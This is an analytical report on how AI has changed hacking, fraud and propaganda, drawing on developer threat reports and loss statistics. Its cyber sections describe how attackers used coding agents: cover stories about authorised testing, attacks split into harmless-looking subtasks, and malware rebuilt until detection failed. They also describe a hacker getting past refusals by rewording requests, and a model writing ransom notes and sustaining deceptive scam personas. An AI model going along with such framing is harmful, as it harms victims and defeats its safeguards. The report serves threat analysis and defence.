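AI now lets one person run intrusions that used to take a team, and the evidence for this has been good since mid-2025. It is much harder to find an effect on the total amount of hacking or the money made from it. Criminals claimed about 50% more ransomware victims in 2025 than in 2024, but victims paid them no more than before. Some of the steepest rises in hacking also came before anyone had reported an AI running an attack. Defenders got the strongest models months before the public could download anything similar. That head start helps with flaws nobody has found yet, but many attacks in 2026 relied on old flaws and stolen passwords.

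### From writing code to running attacks

In 2023 and 2024, hackers mostly used language models to prepare for attacks. People still had to break into systems, look around and decide what to steal. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups with ties to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. These groups had used the models to research targets, translate technical papers, debug scripts and draft phishing emails. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 added little to what the groups could already do with existing tools.

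Coding agents changed this. An agent is a program that runs a model's commands on a computer, returns the output to the model and repeats until the task is done. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, but attackers can use the same loop to move through someone else's network. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu distinguishes attacks in which a model writes malware, or helps engineers write it, from attacks in which "AI works the intrusion itself". The security firm Trend Micro describes the same progression, from AI drafting text to AI running the whole operation.

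Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case of the second kind. A single criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign that may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped with the break-ins, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as legitimate ones and helped decide which data to take.

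The criminal then threatened to publish the stolen data, which included medical records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher. Anthropic did not say how much victims paid, so the campaign is better evidence of how much work one person could do than of how much money they could make.

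### Espionage with little human labour

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

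Human operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack or using stolen passwords to get further into a network. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

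Anthropic estimated from the speed and pattern of the requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans did the rest, including making the most important decisions. Claude made mistakes that a human team would have been less likely to make. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group used mostly standard, freely available tools. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into the same few organisations without AI, though it would have needed more people to attack 30 at about the same time.

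By 2026, these methods had spread to other kinds of attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies attacked Ukrainian and other European government bodies, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that connect the spies to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

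The Russian operators used AI at every stage, from building lists of targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Their AI agents tested the group's malicious software against security products and, if it was detected, altered and rebuilt it until it passed. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Antivirus companies have traditionally made spies' work harder by publishing a way to recognise each new tool, which forces the spies to build another. Anthropic thinks AI could reverse this advantage, at least in theory, because spies may have a new version ready before defenders can respond to the last one.

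The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. They also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, in order to reach people connected with Ukraine.

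### Data theft by loosely organised criminals

In the same report, Anthropic describes several people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding money not to publish it. They worked separately, with their own tools. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and access keys that developers had accidentally left in them. Once a key gave access to a system, the human often set a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to AI.

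At one technology provider, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. At an airline, they got into systems holding records on tens of millions of passengers. One member broke into an online software provider and used its connections to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same member then took login tokens (which keep a user signed in) for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

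ShinyHunters stole data on this scale before it had capable agents, so AI doesn't account for all of the theft. The speed of the attacks is a clearer sign that AI made the attackers more capable. They also had little need to understand each victim's systems, because the AI worked those out during the attack. Some of them carelessly exposed their own servers and access keys, which suggests that AI was at least partly making up for limited skill.

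*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case from the security researchers OALABS that supports that reading. A young man in Ethiopia broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving them only vague instructions. He was careless, and edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that he had permission. Both models were closed, so their developers could have cut him off, but the models' safeguards barely slowed him down.

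Anthropic's reports are the most detailed public record of such attacks, but they have limits. The company sees only what people do with Claude, and it describes its published cases as notable rather than typical. It also profits when customers believe that AI is powerful and that Anthropic polices it carefully. But admitting that criminals used its product to rob other companies is embarrassing, and evidence from an attacker's own files in the OALABS case supports similar conclusions.

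### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

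Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between machines on a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Over the year, requests shifted modestly from building tools towards working inside networks. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system, for example, rose by 8.9%.

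The increase from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their score also measures how worrying an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded, so an account can score highly for developing malicious software that nobody ever used.

The finding about skill seems more important. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, and in the second half of the year more users of low or moderate skill were asking for help with live operations. The NCSC had forecast that novices would gain nothing in lateral movement. It was right that such use would be uncommon, but by early 2026 its estimate looked too low.

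### The first ransomware run by AI

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security firm Sysdig considers the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware attack from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER. The AI entered a server through a known flaw, collected passwords and moved on to a second server, which held a company's databases. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code during the attack. When one login failed, it found and fixed the cause within 31 seconds. Clark takes that speed and the running commentary in the code as evidence that nobody was typing the commands.

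The attack did a lot of damage but was badly designed for making money. The AI encrypted 1,342 configuration files and deleted the originals along with several databases. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the files even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, although the address belongs to a working wallet and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it.

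Some security researchers objected to calling the attack fully automatic. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who points out that a human directed the model and, judging by the lost key, did so like an amateur. This correction is fair but not very reassuring, because an incompetent extortionist with a capable agent can accidentally destroy data that a competent one would have a reason to keep recoverable. According to Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, the operator had returned by 20 July with software built to destroy companies' AI models.

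The second attack was more successful and used less AI. Between 10 and 19 September 2026, a criminal working with the ransomware group 3AM attacked a group of British schools. Baciu, whose firm Bitdefender investigated the attack, concluded that a person chose the steps while a model did the repetitive work. When a command failed, the next attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether it was a small edit or a complete rewrite, and a person would have needed longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took several minutes, which suggested that somebody was reading the results and deciding what to do next.

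*3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker reached 50 machines, encrypted 37 of them and copied 40 financial files. Bitdefender found nothing in the attack that required skills or money the criminals didn't already have. Bitdefender expects more attacks of this kind in 2027 because they make economic sense. Its evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial, because the investigators never had access to the attacker's machine. They don't know which model was used or whether a person was copying commands back and forth by hand.

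### Have the totals changed?

If AI made attackers much more effective, total harm should eventually rise faster than before. Some of the best figures on harm are for ransomware, because criminals publish the names of many victims and cryptocurrency payments leave a public trace.

Chainalysis, a firm that tracks ransom payments, counted $820 million in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that this was the second yearly fall in a row and that payments were below those of 2020 and 2021. The latest fall may not be real. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million. A similar revision would bring 2025 to about $900 million, so it is safer to call payments flat from 2024 to 2025.

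The number of victims rose sharply over the same period. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counts the organisations that criminals name on the websites where they threaten to publish stolen data. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports how attackers got in, based on a survey of 2,158 managers whose organisations were attacked. The table also includes data breach figures from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, and figures from the security firms Mandiant and VulnCheck on how quickly attackers exploit a flaw.

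| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments | $892 million in 2024 | $820 million in 2025, likely to go up | Flat |
| Share of ransomware victims who paid | 78.9% in 2022 | 28.8% in 2025 | Fell every year, fastest in 2025 |
| Victims named on criminals' websites | 977 in the first quarter of 2024 | 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026 | Jumped by early 2025, then levelled off |
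| Ransomware attacks that began with a software flaw | 32% in the 2025 survey | 18% in the 2026 survey | Fell sharply |
| Reported US data breaches | About 1,800 in 2022 | About 3,200 in 2023 and 3,300 in 2025 | Jumped in 2023, then levelled off |
| Average time from a flaw's patch to its first known use in an attack | 32 days in 2021–22 | 5 days in 2023 | Fell sharply by 2023 |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of disclosure | About 27% in 2023 | About 29% in 2025 | Little change |

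Three of these series moved sharply in the attackers' favour, but too early for AI agents to explain the change. US breaches and the speed of exploitation both jumped in 2023, when models could do little more than help with code. The number of named ransomware victims more than doubled between early 2024 and early 2025, before Anthropic's first extortion case of this kind in the summer of 2025. The count for the first quarter of 2026 was the second-highest for any first quarter on record, behind 2025. AI may have helped earlier with phishing and code, but nobody has shown that it caused these increases.

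More recent figures do suggest growth, but estimates of its size vary. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 6,256 ransomware victims in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint gives the increase over the first half of 2025 as 45% in one place and 32% in another. Campus Technology's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group recorded a 23% increase in the third quarter. Agents that let criminals attack more organisations could explain this growth, but so could new criminal groups. Check Point Research found that one of these, The Gentlemen, went from 40 victims to 166 in a single quarter.

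Claims on criminals' websites are also an imperfect measure, because criminals sometimes exaggerate and a victim who pays quickly may never be listed. If AI made it easier to attack small organisations that can't pay much, the number of victims would rise while the total paid stayed flat. The 2025 figures fit this only partly. If the number of victims rose by 50% and the share who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, about a third fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. Criminals seem to have attacked more widely while making most of their money from fewer victims.

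Ransom payment totals also leave out most of the harm. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all known ransomware victims paid in 2025. Ransomware figures also exclude the Russian espionage. The payment totals are good evidence that AI hadn't caused a surge in ransomware income by the end of 2025, but they don't cover the JADEPUFFER and 3AM attacks, which came later.

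### How defenders have used AI

Defenders can search their own software for flaws with the same models, and they have had some successes. In July 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. The flaw was in SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. A month later, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, up from 37% in the semi-final a year earlier, and patched 68%, up from 25%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

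Fixing flaws is harder in practice than contests make it look. A developer has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Many widely used free programs depend on a few volunteers, who may not have time for large numbers of reports from AI. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched a programme called Patch the Planet to help secure open-source software. According to Uren, researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find flaws, so defenders don't always need the strongest closed ones.

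Attackers have also used AI to search for new flaws. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, who had agents searching security products and network equipment around the clock. One of their workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, which many websites run on, and broke into at least four sites with it. Separately, the activist broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

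AI developers have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public while selected organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Guru and colleagues describe the model as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic blocks some requests on its most capable public models, such as requests to develop ransomware, and asks people who do legitimate security work to verify themselves before using some other functions.

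These restrictions seem to have held, at least for a while. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models in the cases it disrupted up to August 2026, although it can report only what it detects. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. But in the process he stole access keys for existing models from an AI company and attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days. Account bans do little to stop people who use other customers' accounts. The lone activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

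Some effective defences have nothing to do with AI. In June 2026, an international police campaign called Operation Endgame took down 106 servers and domains used to spread malware, and Dutch police cleaned nearly 15,000 infected websites. Criminal services often return after a takedown, in one case within three months, but they lose time and money rebuilding, and their customers trust them less. Police action, better backups and a growing refusal to pay could all have held down ransom payments while AI made attackers more productive.

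### The months before open-weight models caught up

In the last week of June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action warning that AI was accelerating the "speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren reads this as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, and he agrees. He thinks the Ethiopian hacker could by then have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer. In his view, governments should focus on making ordinary organisations harder to attack.

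Defenders had little time, since in AISI's tests Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about five months behind the frontier in hacking. A large software company can search its main products for flaws and release fixes in five months. But the delay does little for a school or small hospital that takes a year to install updates, because attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from its training data and exercises, while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these restrictions. It therefore failed twice as often as that version, but it still did better than its predecessor.

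This kind of safeguard is harder to undo than refusal training. Removing a model's refusals restores access to an ability it already has, but adding missing knowledge takes further training, with suitable data and hardware. Even so, AISI's results show how much ability was left. Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good commercial reasons to keep. The company's stated aim is also modest. It doesn't want to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and any model meets that standard if a closed model can already do the same things. Yet the harm from an open-weight release comes mainly from giving existing capabilities to people who couldn't get or keep access to them before.

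The record is mixed on whether defenders used the months they had. The share of ransomware attacks that began with a software flaw fell from 32% to 18% between the two Sophos surveys, which is encouraging. Even if the total number of attacks grew by half in that time, fewer would have started this way. Better patching may be part of the reason, but criminals may also have found it easier to trick people. Malicious email and phishing together accounted for half of the attacks in the 2026 survey, and language models have been good at writing convincing messages from the start.

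The cases of 2026 are less encouraging. JADEPUFFER got into its second target's systems using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with passwords or keys that somebody had already exposed. Bitdefender never found out how the attacker first got into the British schools, but everything that followed used familiar methods. It recommended equally familiar defences, such as protecting the backups, separating the administrators' accounts and putting security software on every machine. The organisations in these cases needed the staff and money to fix problems that were already public, not a stronger model to find their weaknesses. Early access to Mythos didn't provide that staff or money.

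## How much fraud has AI added?

Fraudsters now use AI at every stage of a fraud, but its effect on total losses is hard to detect. Reported US losses rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but they grew faster in percentage terms before 2023, when few criminals had a capable chatbot. Two rough calculations put AI's share of the increase since 2023 at about a tenth and about a third, and neither figure is a firm limit. British losses have changed little since 2020, and the kinds of fraud where a faked voice or face should help most have been shrinking there.

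### Scams run with chatbots

Fraud takes a lot of labour. Scammers have to find victims, write to them in their own language, keep them talking for weeks and produce documents that look real. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into a "ping" (contacting a stranger), a "zing" (stirring up strong emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money), and describes two operations, both very probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for all three stages.

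The first scam defrauded men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating service called Klub Romantis, and paid to show them on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed each victim to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit.

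The workers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports on how much they hoped to take from each victim in a final payment they called the "kill". Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The second operation targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, and one of their websites impersonated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards and attorney registration records, but most often to translate, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. OpenAI concluded that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, however much AI the scammers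 use.

Anthropic found a more automated business, a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people users could chat with, while advertising the service as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting. The apps also had gig workers, about one for every three personas, who could make video calls and follow users on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for the gig workers to send, and an image-editing model made profile pictures.

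Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. A person typing a message every 30 seconds would send 960 in an eight-hour day, so the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to send as many. Claude therefore added a lot of labour, though Anthropic does not say how much the studio earned. The safeguards did little because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness.

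### Faked voices and faces

One of the best-documented deepfake payment frauds took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing until a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the deepfakes from publicly available footage.

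Losses on that scale seem to be rare, or else victims rarely recognise the cause. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), businesses that mentioned AI in their complaints lost about $30 million in 2025 to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. That is 1% of all losses to this kind of fraud and not much more than Arup lost in one case. Victims also reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often with a cloned voice.

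### Do AI-written messages deceive more people?

Experiments suggest that AI can match a skilled fraudster. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Generic emails persuaded 12% to click a link. Emails that human experts tailored to the recipient persuaded 54%, as did emails an AI system researched and wrote by itself. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, 56% clicked.

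With only about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% could easily be chance. The gap between those rates and 12% is much more reliable, but it mostly shows the value of tailoring a message to its reader, which people could already do. AI's contribution is to make tailoring cheap enough to use on thousands of strangers. The experiment also measured only clicks, and a victim who clicks may still refuse to pay.

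Cloned voices are convincing too. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the fakes only about 60% of the time. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai and colleagues, 2023) found that 529 participants spotted 73% of the fakes. Both studies show that a faked call can work, but neither asked anyone for money, so they don't measure how many more people it would defraud than a good human impersonator would.

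### What the official figures count

The longest comparable series come from the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection agency) and UK Finance (the British banking trade body). The FTC figures are mainly from *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), which gives rounded amounts for most years. The 2020 figure is inferred from the report's statement that losses have risen by nearly 430% since then. The British figures are from *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. In these, "authorised" fraud means the victim was tricked into making the payment, and the rest is mostly the misuse of stolen card details.

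| Year | FBI, all reported losses | FTC, all reported fraud | UK, all payment fraud | UK, authorised fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | about $3 billion | £1,205 million | £421 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | over $6 billion | £1,314 million | £583 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | nearly $9 billion | £1,212 million | £485 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | over $10 billion | £1,168 million | £460 million |
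| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion | £1,228 million | £484 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | £1,280 million | £576 million |

The two American series overlap, because the FBI passes its complaints to the FTC's database. The FBI total also includes crimes other than fraud, such as ransomware, but fraud made up 85% of it in 2025.

In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints "AI Related" whenever they contained "a reference to artificial intelligence". That year it labelled 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. The figures for individual types of crime cover only about 13,500 of the labelled complaints, so some of these figures may be too low.

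Counts based on the label can be too low or too high. The FBI acknowledges that many victims never learn that a chatbot wrote to them. But someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention AI even if the fraudster never used it. The FBI didn't use the label before 2025, so there are no earlier counts from which to measure a trend.

### A test against the earlier trend

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Llama 2 in July 2023. If AI had transformed fraud, losses should have grown faster after 2023 than before. The next table shows the average annual growth in losses.

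| Series | 2020 to 2023 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 44% | 29% |
| FTC | about 50% | about 26% |
| UK, all payment fraud | −1% | 5% |
| UK, authorised fraud | 3% | 12% |

Fraud growth slowed in the US and sped up in Britain. But the British increase began from a low point, and authorised fraud there was still slightly below its 2021 level in 2025. The American slowdown looks less clear in dollars, because losses reported to the FBI rose by an average of $2.8 billion a year up to 2023 and by $4.2 billion a year afterwards.

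How much of the $8.4 billion increase since 2023 is due to AI depends on what would have happened without it. AI would account for $893 million, or 11% of the increase, if the FBI's label covers every loss that AI caused, there were no such losses in 2023, and none of the labelled money would have been lost anyway.

A second approach assumes that without AI, losses would have kept rising by $2.8 billion a year, reaching $18.0 billion in 2025. Actual losses were $2.8 billion higher. If AI caused all of that excess, it accounts for 34% of the increase in losses. The same calculation on the FTC's rounded figures gives about 21%.

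These results depend heavily on how fast losses would have grown without AI. If losses had instead kept growing by 44% a year, they would have reached almost $26 billion in 2025, well above the real figure, and there would be no excess to attribute to AI. But the early growth period included the pandemic, when people moved much of their lives online, so growth might have slowed anyway. If losses would have stopped growing in 2023 without AI, AI could account for the whole increase since then. The test rules out an obvious break in the trend, but AI could still have contributed substantially.

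Judging by which frauds have grown most, cloned voices and faces probably haven't driven the increase. In Britain, losses to "CEO fraud", the category closest to the Arup case, fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Losses to people impersonating banks or the police were the lowest since 2020. Fake investments, fake goods, romance scams and advance-fee scams all reached record levels. In the United States, losses to impostors grew from $2.95 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while losses to investment fraud grew twice as fast, from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion (FTC, 2026). Chatbots remain a plausible cause, since they can keep up the long conversations that many investment and romance scams depend on.

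### Other reasons for the growth

Cryptocurrency is one of the strongest rival explanations for the rise in fraud losses. FBI complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total. They also accounted for about half of that year's increase. Victims can use cryptocurrency to send large sums abroad within minutes, and they have little chance of getting the money back. In 2024, Americans reported losing more through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other payment methods combined, according to the FTC (2025).

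Criminals have also industrialised fraud. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. These groups had cheap forced labour before they had good chatbots, which may be one reason AI's labour savings haven't produced a visible jump in losses. AI probably helps them more with languages, since both of OpenAI's cases involved translation. Social media gives them a way to reach victims. Reported losses to scams on these platforms are eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), while fraud losses as a whole are about five times higher.

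AI and these other causes can contribute to the same losses. About three-quarters of the losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related also involved cryptocurrency, so there may be no accurate way to divide those losses between AI and cryptocurrency.

Changes in reporting could greatly affect the figures, because most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study that found only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims reported it to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, and estimates that the true cost in 2024 could have been as high as $196 billion. If the share who reported rose from 4.8% to 6%, recorded losses could grow by 25% with no extra fraud. Some jumps in the data look like changes in record-keeping. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, which better-written emails alone could hardly explain.

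Fraud reports to the FTC were stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38% (FTC, 2025). More persuasive scams could explain this, but so could fewer reports from people who spotted a scam in time. The FTC attributes the longer-term rise in losses largely to more people losing $100,000 or more.

Different incentives for banks may partly explain why Britain and America diverged. Rules introduced in 2024 require British banks to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses covered. British banks also stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Fraudsters may have become more productive in Britain too, while the banks absorbed much of the effect.

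UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, and it records the loss only once the fraud is confirmed. Some of the losses in the 2025 figures therefore come from scams that began before chatbots were much use to fraudsters, while scams that began in 2025 may not appear for several years. The dating apps that Anthropic identified were running in April 2026, after all of these data series end.

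## Has AI-made propaganda changed opinions or elections?

Propagandists now make large amounts of material with AI, but most of the operations that AI developers have exposed reached few real people. Nobody has shown that AI propaganda decided a national election. In experiments, however, chatbots change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters. These findings can both be true because experimenters pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and few people do that in ordinary life.

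AI-made propaganda raises three separate questions: how much of it people produce, how many others see it, and whether it changes what they think or do. Developers' reports are good evidence of what operators produced but weaker evidence of who saw it. The best evidence of effects on opinion comes from experiments.

### How investigators rate an operation's reach

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories:

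1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It either spreads to other communities on that platform or appears on several platforms without spreading further.
3. It appears on several platforms and spreads to several communities.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

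The scale measures where material spreads, so it indicates audience size only roughly and doesn't show whether anyone believed the material. An operation can reach Category Four because of an article on a little-read regional news site and still have far fewer readers than one in Category Three. The table shows ten of the thirteen operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report and Anthropic's September 2026 report.

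| Operation | Audience that investigators found | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; some regional news sites | Low Four | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist | A page with about 3,000 followers; several African news sites | Low Four | OpenAI |
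| Posts for Rybar, a Russian network | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High Three | OpenAI |
| Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Single-digit views for videos; at most 108 for an image | Not rated | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four | Anthropic |
| Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post; at least one item went on air | Not rated | Anthropic |
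| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Little visible engagement with at least 8,913 articles | Two | Anthropic |
| Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts, with no sign of spread to real communities | Two | Anthropic |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Videos on several channels, with no evidence of a wider audience | Three | Anthropic |
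| Pro-government posts in Kenya | No real audience found | One | Anthropic |

The other three operations, two concerning Iran and one linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, were in Categories Two and Three. None of the thirteen was rated above Category Four.

### An audience is harder to make than an article

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. One of the network's users had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. Since all six posts came from the same prompt, the accounts' existing followings probably explain most of the difference in views.

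The Russian state-media cases fit this pattern. Four people used Claude to help with sub-editing for outlets that already had audiences. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the former editor also spread false and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu, whose party nevertheless won a majority. Anthropic doesn't know what share of the outlets' work went through Claude. The outlets would have had material to publish without it, so AI probably did more to save them labour than to attract readers.

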